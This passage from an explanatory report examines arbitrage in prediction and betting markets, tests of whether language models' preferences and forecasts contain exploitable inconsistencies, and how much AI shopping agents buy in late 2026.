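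They also looked for contradictions whether or not anyone had exploited them, and found at least one between the Yes and No prices for 7,051 of about 17,200 outcomes. The typical gap was around 40 cents on the dollar, which is suspiciously large. They used the prices of completed trades and carried each one forward for up to two and a half hours until the next trade, so a recorded price could be out of date. Suppose Yes last traded at 30 cents an hour ago, and good news has since raised its price to 70 cents. If No then trades at 30 cents, the two recorded prices sum to 60 cents, although nobody can still buy Yes for 30.

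The way Polymarket handles orders also gives reason to doubt gaps between the Yes and No prices for the same outcome. It keeps a single list of orders for both, and shows a bid of 40 cents for Yes as an offer of No at 60 cents. Gebele and colleagues recorded 308 million messages from Polymarket's data feed over a week in May 2026 and found that the Yes and No orders mirrored each other exactly, apart from 20 isolated mismatches. They concluded that such gaps are errors in the data, not chances to trade.

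That still leaves $29 million against $291,424 for shares in different outcomes, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Gebele and colleagues' rules must miss some real arbitrage, such as when a trader took a minute to gather the shares before converting them, or ignored a candidate with no chance. But their figure is probably the better guide to contradictions that existed at a single moment, because their rules allow less time for prices to move between purchases.

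Their overall total of $1.12 million, which covers a longer period, also depends on some judgement. They excluded 75 conversions that made three accounts $381,748 in seven minutes in December 2025, because these looked like transfers between related accounts. Only about $206,000 of the total came from turning full sets of No shares into cash. Most of the rest depends partly on the sale prices of leftover Yes shares or on estimates of their value.

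About 97% of the $1.12 million came through the conversion tool, and $32,283 came from full sets that traders could hold until the result. So traders made most of their money in the direction where contradictions are now rarest, presumably because they correct those quickly and leave many of the others alone. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 until July 2024 to about 20 cents in late 2024 and 2025, and to about 8 cents by early 2026. More competition would explain this, though the mix of markets also changed.

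### Seven gaps in 173 basketball games

In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) avoided relying on old trade prices by recording the orders available during 173 professional basketball games in February and March 2026. They checked each market every few seconds and collected 75 million snapshots.

Cheng and colleagues found 37 gaps between the prices of the two sides of a bet across 3,042 markets. Thirty of these appeared after the game had ended, when most traders had withdrawn their orders and nobody could realistically trade against those that remained. The other seven lasted a median of 3.6 seconds, about the same as the time between checks, so they may have been shorter. An arbitrageur spending at most $100 on each could have made $210 in total, mostly from one game. Cheng and colleagues consider the seven gaps genuine, but Gebele and colleagues'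 later check of the data feed suggests that some or all may be errors.

Contradictions between related bets were more common. A team that wins by at least two points also wins the game, so a bet that it will win by two or more should never cost more than a bet that it will win. Suppose a bet on team A to win costs 60 cents, and a bet that A won't win by two or more costs 39 cents. Buying both costs 99 cents and pays at least $1, or $2 if A wins by exactly one point.

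Cheng and colleagues found 290 contradictions of this kind, nearly all during play and mostly near the end of games, when a single basket can change the odds sharply. They were present 0.18% of the time during games and lasted a median of 16 seconds, and none led to the $2 payout.

Few shares were also available at the contradictory prices. In 77% of cases, an arbitrageur couldn't have spent the full $100 and could have bought only about 15 pairs of shares on average, for a profit of roughly 15 cents at the median return of about 1%. All 290 together would have made $560. With the seven simpler gaps included, the total is about $4.50 a game, while the market on who would win averaged $1.4 million in trades.

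## Why do price gaps between betting markets last?

Price gaps between betting markets last mainly because anyone who bets on both sides of a gap usually has to leave the money there until the event ends, and can often place only small bets. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) compared 102,275 events on ten betting platforms. About 6% had an equivalent or logically related bet on another platform. Even among the most heavily traded of these, prices typically differed by 2% to 4% after trading costs.

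Cheng and colleagues found that price gaps between the two sides of a single basketball bet lasted a few seconds. Many pairs of equivalent bets on different platforms offered a profit almost the whole time both were open. Other pairs almost never did, because fees exceeded the gap.

### Bets that only look the same

Polymarket immediately pays $1 for a pair of Yes and No shares. Someone who holds the Yes share on Kalshi, an American exchange, and the No share on Polymarket is just as sure of getting $1, but has to wait for the result because neither platform accepts the other's shares.

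Gebele and Matthes say price gaps last because there is no shared way to establish that two bets are the same. Each platform writes its own descriptions and chooses its own deadlines and sources for results. For example, Kalshi's market on the highest temperature in New York uses the weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses the one at LaGuardia Airport.

Suppose both platforms offer a bet that the temperature will reach 90°F, but Kalshi uses the temperature at Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia. A trader buys Yes on Kalshi for 45 cents and No on Polymarket for 50 cents, expecting to make 5 cents whatever happens. If the temperature peaks at 89°F at Central Park and 91°F at LaGuardia, both bets lose. The two prices didn't contradict each other, because they were for different events. The researchers' matching software and the person who checked its work both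 missed this difference in location, but the researchers found no other such mistake when they compared the matched bets' rules and results.

In the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket settled its market when the media called the result, while Kalshi waited for the inauguration. Before election night, their prices for a Trump win differed by about 3 cents on average after costs, and sometimes by 7 cents. A trader could try to profit from the gap by buying Yes on one platform and No on the other. But someone who bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket would lose both bets if the media called Trump the winner and he never took office. Someone who made the opposite trade would lose both if the media called the race for his opponent and Trump took office anyway. Both outcomes were unlikely, but the trade risked 97 cents to make 3, so even a small chance of losing both bets could cancel the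 expected profit.

The wait for settlement is a better explanation for why price gaps last than for why they open. Kalshi mainly serves Americans, and Polymarket operated under different legal restrictions, so partly different groups of people set the two prices. An event's price was often higher on one platform than on the other for most of the time that both markets were open.

### A 3-cent gap over a month and a year

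Suppose a trader can buy Yes on one platform for 50 cents and No on another for 47 cents, and both platforms will settle the question the same way. The pair costs 97 cents and pays $1, so $1,000 earns about $31 when the bets settle. The trader could instead earn $40 a year by putting the $1,000 in a savings account at 4%.

| Fees per pair | Profit on $1,000 | Compared with savings, if the event is a month away | Compared with savings, if it is a year away |
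|---|---|---|---|
| None | $31 | $28 better | $9 worse |
| 1 cent | $20 | $17 better | $20 worse |
| 2 cents | $10 | $7 better | $30 worse |

Without fees, the trade earns more than the savings account only if the event is less than about nine months away. With a 1-cent fee, the limit is about six months. The trader could close the trade earlier if the prices converged, but can't count on that.

Some gaps are much larger than 3 cents. Gebele and Matthes simulated a trader who always picked the equivalent pair with the highest annual return and held it until it settled. Starting in 2022, this trader made 1,219% in 800 days from 15 trades, or about 19% per trade, compounded. That percentage doesn't show how much money the trader could have staked before moving the prices.

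### Why a certain dollar can cost 96 cents

The wait for a payout affects prices even on a single platform. For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could pay about 96 cents for a bet that would pay a dollar if Jesus Christ did not return that year. A certain dollar a year from now is worth only about 96 cents today to someone who can earn 4% elsewhere, so the price need not mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

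Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, write the price of a bet as P = p × D, where p is the probability that the bet wins and D is what traders will pay now for a guaranteed dollar at settlement. If D is 0.96, a bet that is certain to win (p = 1) costs 96 cents.

To estimate D, the researchers looked at Polymarket bets that had stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and had no large reversal later. The longer these bets had left to run, the further their prices fell short of what they eventually paid, by about 1.7 cents for each extra 100 days. Depending on which of the highest prices they treated as certain, the researchers estimated that traders wanted an average return of 3% to 7% a year for waiting. Allowing for this removed 48% to 88% of the pattern.

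The higher figures may overstate the cost of waiting, because any remaining doubt about the outcome also lowers the price. But the adjustment worked about as well on events that the researchers hadn't used to estimate D, so its success wasn't just a result of fitting the same data.

Platforms can reduce the discount by letting traders withdraw some of their money early. Suppose an event has eight possible outcomes, and a trader holds one No share in each of the seven that almost certainly won't happen. Polymarket's conversion tool turns these into $6 in cash and a Yes share in the eighth outcome. The trader then has to wait for settlement only on the Yes share, so a 4-cent discount on it comes to less than 0.6 cents for each of the original seven shares.

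Differences in interest payments could also create a price gap between platforms, even if all their traders held the same beliefs. Kalshi pays interest on the money behind its customers' bets, and its near-certain bets trade closer to $1 than Polymarket's. Suppose a bet that an event won't happen costs 96 cents on Polymarket, and a bet that it will costs 1 cent on Kalshi. Buying both costs 97 cents and pays $1, but if the event is a year away, the 3-cent profit is roughly what the money would have earned in a bank.

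Some people pay to avoid even a short wait. After an event is over but before Polymarket pays out, holders of winning shares can often sell them for 99.9 cents, a tenth of a cent below the payout. One account made $23,616 from 34,994 purchases of these shares, typically earning 4 cents on a purchase and waiting about an hour. Selling at a small discount to get cash sooner needn't involve inconsistent preferences.

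### Arbitrage with other people's money

In textbooks, arbitrage needs no money and has no risk. Shleifer and Vishny (1997) show in *The Limits of Arbitrage* how both assumptions can fail, using contracts for the future delivery of German government bonds. Suppose the same contract costs DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt, and puts down a deposit of DM6,500. If both prices move to DM242,500, the arbitrageur makes DM5,000.

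But the Frankfurt price might first rise to DM250,000, and the Frankfurt exchange would then demand another DM5,000 from the arbitrageur. The trade would still make a profit if held until the prices meet, and it would be more attractive than before because the gap has doubled. But an arbitrageur who couldn't find the money would have to close it at a loss.

Professional arbitrageurs usually invest other people's money, which makes this problem worse. Clients who don't understand the trade may see only that it has lost money. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fund that puts all its money into such a trade goes from F to F × (1 + a × r), where r is its return and a measures how strongly clients react to results. If a $100 million fund loses 10% and a is 1, it has $90 million left. If a is 2, clients withdraw another $10 million. Funds can therefore have the least to invest when prices are furthest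 apart, and managers who foresee this will be more cautious from the start.

In a prediction market, a trader who has paid in full for a Yes share and a No share can't be asked for more money if the gap widens. But the pair ties up 97 cents for every dollar it will pay out, whereas the bond trader put down only DM6,500 to trade two contracts worth DM240,000 and DM245,000. Large funds may also find the markets too small. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, reports that patchy trading gives individual trades an outsize effect on the prices of financial bets.

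### Bookmakers that turn winners away

A bookmaker sets its own odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets. A betting exchange lets customers bet against each other and takes a commission. An arbitrageur can bet on a team with a bookmaker and against the same team on an exchange.

Suppose a bookmaker pays $2.10, including the stake, for each dollar bet on a home win, while the exchange's customers will bet on the same team at $2.00. The exchange charges 5% of winnings. The arbitrageur bets $100 with the bookmaker and accepts a $107.69 bet on the exchange. If the home team wins, the arbitrageur gains $110 from the bookmaker and loses $107.69 on the exchange. Otherwise, the arbitrageur loses $100 to the bookmaker and gains $102.31 on the exchange after the fee. Either way, the profit is $2.31, or about 1.1% of the money at stake.

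Franck, Verbeek and Nuesch (2009), in *Inter-market Arbitrage in Sports Betting*, looked for combinations of bets that guaranteed a profit in 5,478 football matches. They found only ten using bookmakers alone, but 1,450 using a bookmaker and an exchange. When they later extended the study to 12,782 matches, 0.8% offered arbitrage among bookmakers and 19.2% offered it between a bookmaker and the exchange.

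In *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues point out weaknesses in the larger study. The bookmakers' odds had no time stamps, so some might not have been available at the same moment as the exchange's. The exchange prices were taken up to two days before the match, when customers could bet only small amounts.

Grant and colleagues instead collected odds from seven bookmakers within 30 seconds of each other, in the last two hours before 2,132 matches in the 2012–13 season. They found a combination of bets that guaranteed a profit in 545 matches, or about a quarter. The average profit was 1.38%. Someone who staked $1,000 on each combination would have made about $7,500 over the season, if the bookmakers had accepted the bets.

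Traditional European bookmakers such as Ladbrokes change their odds infrequently and restrict customers who seem likely to win. The newer, mostly Asian firms change their odds often and accept bets from anyone. In 84% of the 545 matches, an arbitrageur would have needed to bet with both kinds of firm.

One customer of the British bookmaker Bet365 lost £23,000 on horse races in a day, and the firm raised her betting limit. She won £47,000 the next day, and the firm cut her limit on racing bets to £1. A survey by a British bettors' group in 2016 led to an estimate that bookmakers had closed about 20,000 accounts in six months.

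These restrictions let a bookmaker advertise generous odds without offering them to everyone. Grant and colleagues found that, with stakes weighted by the odds, the bets with traditional firms in the arbitrage combinations made an average of 4 cents per dollar, while those with newer firms lost nearly 5 cents. The arbitrage profit would therefore have come from the traditional firms, if they had allowed the bets. Grant and colleagues didn't try to place the bets, so they didn't measure how much an arbitrageur could have won before being restricted.

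### A trial with real money

Rothschild and Pennock (2012) placed bets as part of their study *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, which covered that year's American presidential election on Dublin-based Intrade and London-based Betfair. On the afternoon of 3 October, a trader could buy a bet on Mitt Romney for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell the same bet for 29.8 cents on Intrade.

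This trade tied up 89.8 cents and would make 10.2 cents before fees. If Romney won, Betfair would take up to 5% of the winnings, leaving a profit of about 6.2 cents, or almost 7% in five weeks, before deducting Intrade's $5 monthly charge and the cost of moving money between pounds and dollars.

The cost of waiting can't explain a gap this large, especially since interest rates were very low. Gaps also tended to grow as the election approached and the wait got shorter. Rothschild and Pennock suggest that gaps lasted because few people had accounts on both exchanges, which served different countries, and because some traders feared that one of the firms might close.

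For eight days, the researchers randomly chose which of two linked pairs of bets to trade and watched the other for comparison. They bet $3,686 in total and expected to earn about $235 (6.38%) over three months, after transaction costs. Their bets didn't seem to close the gaps. The gap grew during the day in six of the eight cases where they traded and in five of the eight where they didn't. The largest gap appeared at midnight after they had finished.

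The researchers also found that they could get better prices and more shares than the exchanges' lists of orders showed. On 16 August, the best advertised prices for Barack Obama shares were 56.9 cents to buy on Intrade and 63.3 cents to sell on Betfair. They bought at 56.6 cents and sold at 63.7, because other traders were waiting to accept better offers without advertising it. Twice they bought more shares than sellers had listed at the lowest asking price, and new orders replaced the old ones within minutes.

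A trader who took every profitable order on display would have made between $1,000 and $5,000 on a typical day late in the campaign. Rothschild and Pennock estimate that someone who bet a little each day and let the orders refill could have made $15,000 to $20,000 over the campaign's last few months. They didn't test whether the gap would reopen after a trader closed it completely.

Even a price gap worth $20,000 may last. A large fund could close it at lower cost but has better opportunities elsewhere, while a small investor faces higher fees and has more to lose if an exchange fails.

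### When can someone profit from a gap?

A visible gap is exploitable if the trader can place both bets, the bets settle on the same facts, and the profit is worth the wait. Small doubts about whether the bets settle on the same facts can cancel most of the profit from a typical gap. Rothschild and Pennock estimated a 1% chance that their matched bets would pay out differently, which they considered cautious. If both bets lose whenever that happens, a pair that costs 97 cents pays an average of 99 cents instead of $1. Even with no fees, the trade then beats a 4% savings account only if the bets settle within about six months.

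A trader must also notice that two prices are related. *Combinatorial Arbitrage in Prediction Markets* (2026) used software to identify 1.9 million logical relations between bets, then simulated trading on Polymarket's past orders. An ideal arbitrageur who took every order on offer and reinvested the money as bets settled would have made 3.5% a week after fees. Most real arbitrageurs would probably have made less, because they would have had to find the relations in time and get to the orders before anyone else. Opportunities lasted longer, and fewer traders seemed to use them, when the relations were harder to find or the trades were more expensive to carry out. Cheaper software could therefore make many of these gaps worth exploiting even if the prices stayed the same.

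Traditional bookmakers can leave inconsistent prices on display because they control who bets and how much. An agent with a preference cycle could similarly protect itself by refusing to deal with anyone who kept making money from it. It would have to recognise those people before they took much money, and it would need other people to trade with.

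## Do language models' choices contain cycles a counterparty could use?

Language models' choices sometimes form cycles, but these are uncommon when the options are easy to compare. A counterparty may find it easier to exploit the way a model's choices change with the order or wording of the options. The evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions, and there seems to be no published experiment in which someone charged a model for each swap around a cycle and counted its losses. The closest work is a 2025 paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites it as showing that a trader could build Dutch books and money pumps from models' inconsistent answers, but doesn't describe any actual trades.

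### Asking a model what it prefers

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or part of a word, and then drawing one. Researchers can therefore measure a preference by offering two options and allowing only a one-word answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) describe two investment portfolios by expected return and risk, tell the model to reply with A or B, and record the probability of each letter. If they can't see the probabilities, they ask the same question many times and count the answers. They also ask every question with the portfolios swapped, because many models favour whichever option comes first. Saying that a model prefers one portfolio means only that it chooses that portfolio more often.

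Because the answers vary, asking each question once can produce a false cycle. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, but contradicts this ranking in 10% of its answers. Its three answers form a cycle if only the answer about A and C is wrong, or if only that answer is right. The chance of this is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. If the model contradicts its ranking 40% of the time, the chance is 24%, almost the same as if it answered at random.

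### Consistency when answers vary

Researchers get around this problem by testing the probabilities instead of single answers. Suppose a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. There are three common tests of whether its choices are consistent:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity** requires it to choose A over C at least half the time.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity** requires it to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. Any model with one ranking passes if its errors come from independent noise of the same kind in how it scores each option.
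- **The mixture test** allows a model to have several consistent rankings and draw one at random for each question. Every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, so the first two percentages can't add up to more than the third plus 100.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | Pass | Fail | Pass |
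| 100% | 100% | 50% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A model's usual choices form a cycle only if it fails the weak test. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time fails the strong test, but its usual choices still follow the order A, B, C. If those rates are 60%, 60% and 40%, its usual choices form a cycle, though it could still be combining several consistent rankings, as the committee does.

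### Clear rankings of portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on portfolios with expected returns between 2% and 18%. When a model usually chose A over B and B over C, they checked whether it also usually chose A over C. Four models always did, and seven did so 96% to 99% of the time. The paper's table gives 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, although the text gives 96% as the lowest score. A model choosing at random would score 50%. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) earlier found that ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity. The few violations all came from versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

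The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed how they presented the options. When A and B were the same portfolio, GPT-4o chose the same letter more than 99% of the time. Adding a third portfolio worse than both also changed the odds between the original two. Gemma 4's average score on this test corresponds to a 15-fold change in those odds, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% to 6% split. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking is fairly stable but that the strength of its preferences varies, which shows only when two options are close.

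### Jokes, cities and runaway cars

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more inconsistency. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair within sets of 50 jokes (which is funnier), cities (which is larger), radioactive isotopes (which has the longer half-life) and people (which one a runaway car should hit).

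For each model and task, the researchers ranked the items by how often the model chose them. They then simulated a model that followed this ranking with random errors, which could be more common when two items were close together. The real models nearly always violated strong transitivity by more than the simulated ones. This held when the researchers analyzed one wording and one order at a time, so a mixture of question formats can't explain the difference.

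The average shortfall on the strong test varied widely. Beyond what the simulation predicted, it was almost zero for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities but about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. These averages don't show how many violations were cycles, but at least one was. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

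Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and that different answers come from different ones. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seems to have placed Denver third among the 50 cities in some rankings and 41st in another. Allowing several rankings often helped predict choices the researchers had set aside. But multiple rankings don't explain all the inconsistency. Gemma 4 31B had also failed the single-ranking test, yet the researchers found only one ranking for it on the runaway car.

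### Seven moral principles

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two briefly described wrongs was worse. The two wrongs violated different principles from a set of seven, which included loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical wellbeing. They presented every pair in both orders at each of six levels of severity, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices across the five models.

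Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the weak test. Eight passed when every choice had to agree with the ranking at least 90% of the time, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. Thirteen sets passed the mixture test.

Reversing the order of the descriptions changed either the model's ranking or its failures of transitivity in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's ranking of physical harm moved from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad.

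This instability disappeared when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers across severity levels and orders. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the mixture test, with very similar rankings. But Gemini had failed the mixture test in all 12 of its separate sets. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from its separate sets.

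### Why the studies disagree

| | Models | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 | Portfolios | Rankings held in 86% to 100% of cases |
| Chawla and colleagues | 7 | Jokes, cities, isotopes, people | One ranking with independent noise doesn't fit, and several often predict better |
| Wasson and colleagues | 5 | Moral violations | 60% of sets passed the weak test and 22% the mixture test |

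Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the options being compared. A portfolio in these tests is just two numbers, and a simple formula that rewards return and penalises risk predicts most of the models' choices. Disloyalty and unfairness are much harder to compare.

Buchanan and Foster averaged a model's answers over both orders of the options before testing for cycles, while Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Averaging is a sensible way to learn what a model generally prefers, but a counterparty who writes the question can use whichever order is more profitable. The portfolio results may therefore make the models look harder to exploit than they are.

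The studies of several rankings also addressed different questions. Chawla and colleagues tested whether several rankings predict choices better than one, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings could fit the probabilities exactly. A mixture can predict better than a single ranking without fitting exactly. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their rankings to answers pooled across wordings and orders, which the moral study found makes a mixture fit better.

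The portfolio and moral studies both tested models that weren't allowed to reason before answering. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which models that reasoned more came closer to satisfying the standard axioms, including transitivity. An agent that reasons before trading may therefore be more consistent than these results suggest, though some of the models in Chawla and colleagues' study did reason before answering. None of the three studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026.

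### Judges that go in circles

Developers often use language models to judge which of two answers is better. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three models as judges of long answers to questions. It checked whether a judge that preferred one answer to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third.

As judges, GPT-4o completed a cycle in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%. Choosing at random would complete one half the time. The researchers used a setting that removes most randomness and took the majority of three answers, so noise probably explains few of these cycles.

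If a model picks a winner by comparing candidates two at a time, someone who controls the order of the comparisons could use these cycles to choose the winner, as the committee's chair could. But the model pays nothing at each step, so this isn't a money pump.

### Forecasts that don't add up

Language models' forecasts can be inconsistent in ways a bettor could exploit. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure this inconsistency by the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. An arbitrageur could make a Dutch book by selling the model a bet on each outcome, with each bet paying $1 if it wins. The arbitrageur would collect $1.10, pay out $1 whichever outcome occurred, and keep 10 cents.

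Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. The arbitrageur pushes the two probabilities to about 45% and 55%, where they add up to 100%, and makes about 1 cent whatever happens. If the original forecasts had been 50% and 51%, the profit would have been about a hundredth of a cent, so this measure gives little weight to the small differences that noise produces.

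Paleka and colleagues used it to check ten logical rules. One is that the chance of two events both happening must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second if the first happens. They also tried correcting a model's forecasts by making it arbitrage its own answers. The corrected forecasts followed the targeted rules more closely, but not the others, and they weren't more accurate.

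*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer models with 14 questions about a stock's return the next day, each asked in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges of returns probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. At those prices, buying a bet on each range and selling one on the combined range would guarantee a profit of 3.3 cents on three $1 bets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

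The average guaranteed profit on these hypothetical bets ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Even a small fee would protect GPT-OSS-120B in most cases, since it offered a profit of at least half a cent in only 15 of 100. Mistral's inconsistencies would remain profitable to exploit at much higher fees. Exploiting either model would require it to quote prices and let the other side choose whether to buy or sell.

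Most of this inconsistency is systematic. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven models and found that two were consistent to within about 2 percentage points on average, while others had inconsistencies that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions.

Irrelevant remarks, such as a user mentioning that their phone battery was at 70%, made the forecasts less consistent. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared. An agent could likewise check related prices together before quoting them.

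Training can also help. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model to predict real events made its forecasts more consistent, even though the researchers hadn't trained it for consistency. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training models against an opponent that searches for Dutch books.

### What a trader could do with each weakness

A counterparty can use a stable preference cycle to take money from a model repeatedly if the model still makes the same choices when it has to pay. The studies of preferences didn't charge for swaps, so they don't measure how much a model would pay for one. Some of the cycles involve outcomes nobody can trade, such as who gets hit by a car. Choices between portfolios are the more realistic case, and the models' choices there rarely formed cycles.

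If a model does have a stable cycle, it could be easier to exploit than a person. People in the arbitrage experiments soon stopped losing money, but a model that handles each offer in a new conversation won't remember the last one unless someone gives it a record. A trader can also look for cycles in advance by questioning another copy of the same model, which costs very little.

If a model's choices depend on the order in which options are listed, a trader can run a money pump on it with only two goods and no preference cycle. Suppose the model picks whichever of two similar portfolios is listed first. The trader offers to swap the model's portfolio for the other one for a small fee, and lists the new one first. The trader then offers the original back in the same way. The model ends up with its original portfolio and has paid two fees.

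Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias towards one position has no economic cost when the portfolios are identical, because the model gets the same thing either way. That is true of a single free choice, but repeated swaps with a fee would cost the model money. However, a fee makes the options slightly different, and their study doesn't show how large a fee would be enough to overcome the bias. The model's owner could block this money pump by asking every question in both orders and trading only if the answers agree. Sensitivity to wording creates a similar risk, which the owner could reduce by rewriting every offer in a standard form.

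Noisy choices can allow a slow money pump if the trader can repeat refused offers and the model answers each one independently. The model that chooses A over B and B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 80% of the time, passes all three tests. It will still swap A for C in 20% of its answers, C for B in 70%, and B for A in 70%. If the fee is too small to affect these choices, the trader needs about eight offers on average to take the model round the loop. For the model with probabilities of 60%, 60% and 40%, whose usual choices do form a cycle, the trader needs five.

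The owner can reduce the noise by asking the model five times and following the majority answer. This cuts the chance of swapping A for C from 20% to about 6%. But if the model's usual choices form a cycle, majority voting makes it easier to exploit, because voting raises a 60% chance of accepting a swap to 68%.

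## Does trade between AI agents supply the other conditions?

Trade between AI agents makes it easier to find an exploitable pattern and use it on many buyers at once. But a money pump needs a buyer who keeps trading the same few goods, and in late 2026, agents still buy very little, people usually approve each purchase, and most orders are for things the owner means to use.

### How much agents buy

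*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that AI agents placed $20 million in orders through the payment company Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments over the same days in 2025, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in 2,000.

About 200 agents, including Meta's Muse, Grok Bot and Instinct, pay through Stripe's digital wallet, Link (Konrad, 2026, in *Data*). *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that these three placed 78% of agent orders in Forter's own network of shops in the week to 29 November. Stripe's $20 million may therefore cover much of what agents bought that weekend.

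Forter also found 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. Forter doesn't give the number of orders, but a multiple that large probably means there were hardly any the year before. The average agent order was $218, so if Stripe's orders were about the same size, $20 million would be about 92,000 orders.

Larger figures usually count purchases that AI only influenced. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an estimate that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in extra sales in 2025, but a person who takes an assistant's advice may still do the buying. Retailers also can't connect agents' visits to sales, according to *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (PYMNTS, 2026). A shopper may find a shop through an agent and then buy elsewhere.

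For now, ordinary mistakes are a bigger risk to owners than preference cycles. Wahba describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the 330 trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work with games.

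### Who approves the purchases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for agents, on 13 November 2026, initially for American subscribers to its Pro plan. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). Users of Meta's Muse also approve each purchase in the chat when it pays through Link (FinWave Japan, *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応*, 2026).

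These checks would make a money pump hard to run. Someone who had to scan a fingerprint for each trade would probably notice that they were swapping one pair of headphones for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first.

OpenAI plans to loosen the checks and expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). But a plan is weak evidence of future trade. OpenAI launched a feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Only 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them, though 54% have used it for some part of their shopping.

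Businesses can already give agents more freedom. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes company cards for agents, with permissions ranging from a single transaction to a recurring budget, and notes that an agent can exceed its authority while staying under its spending limit. A recurring budget comes closest to what a money pump needs. A cap of $500 a month would limit the monthly loss to $500, but it wouldn't stop a trader from taking a cent 10,000 times.

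Other firms keep agents out. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that its customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Amazon blocks outside agents from its site, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

### Taking the first offer

Experiments give some idea of how agents trade when nobody approves their choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which agents for 100 customers bought from agents for 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three dishes or services, plus one or two extras such as parking or live music. A deal that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other deal was worth nothing. For example,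 if a suitable meal costs $20 on average, a customer gains $20 when the agent buys one at that price, but loses $20 if the agent spends it at a restaurant without the required parking.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

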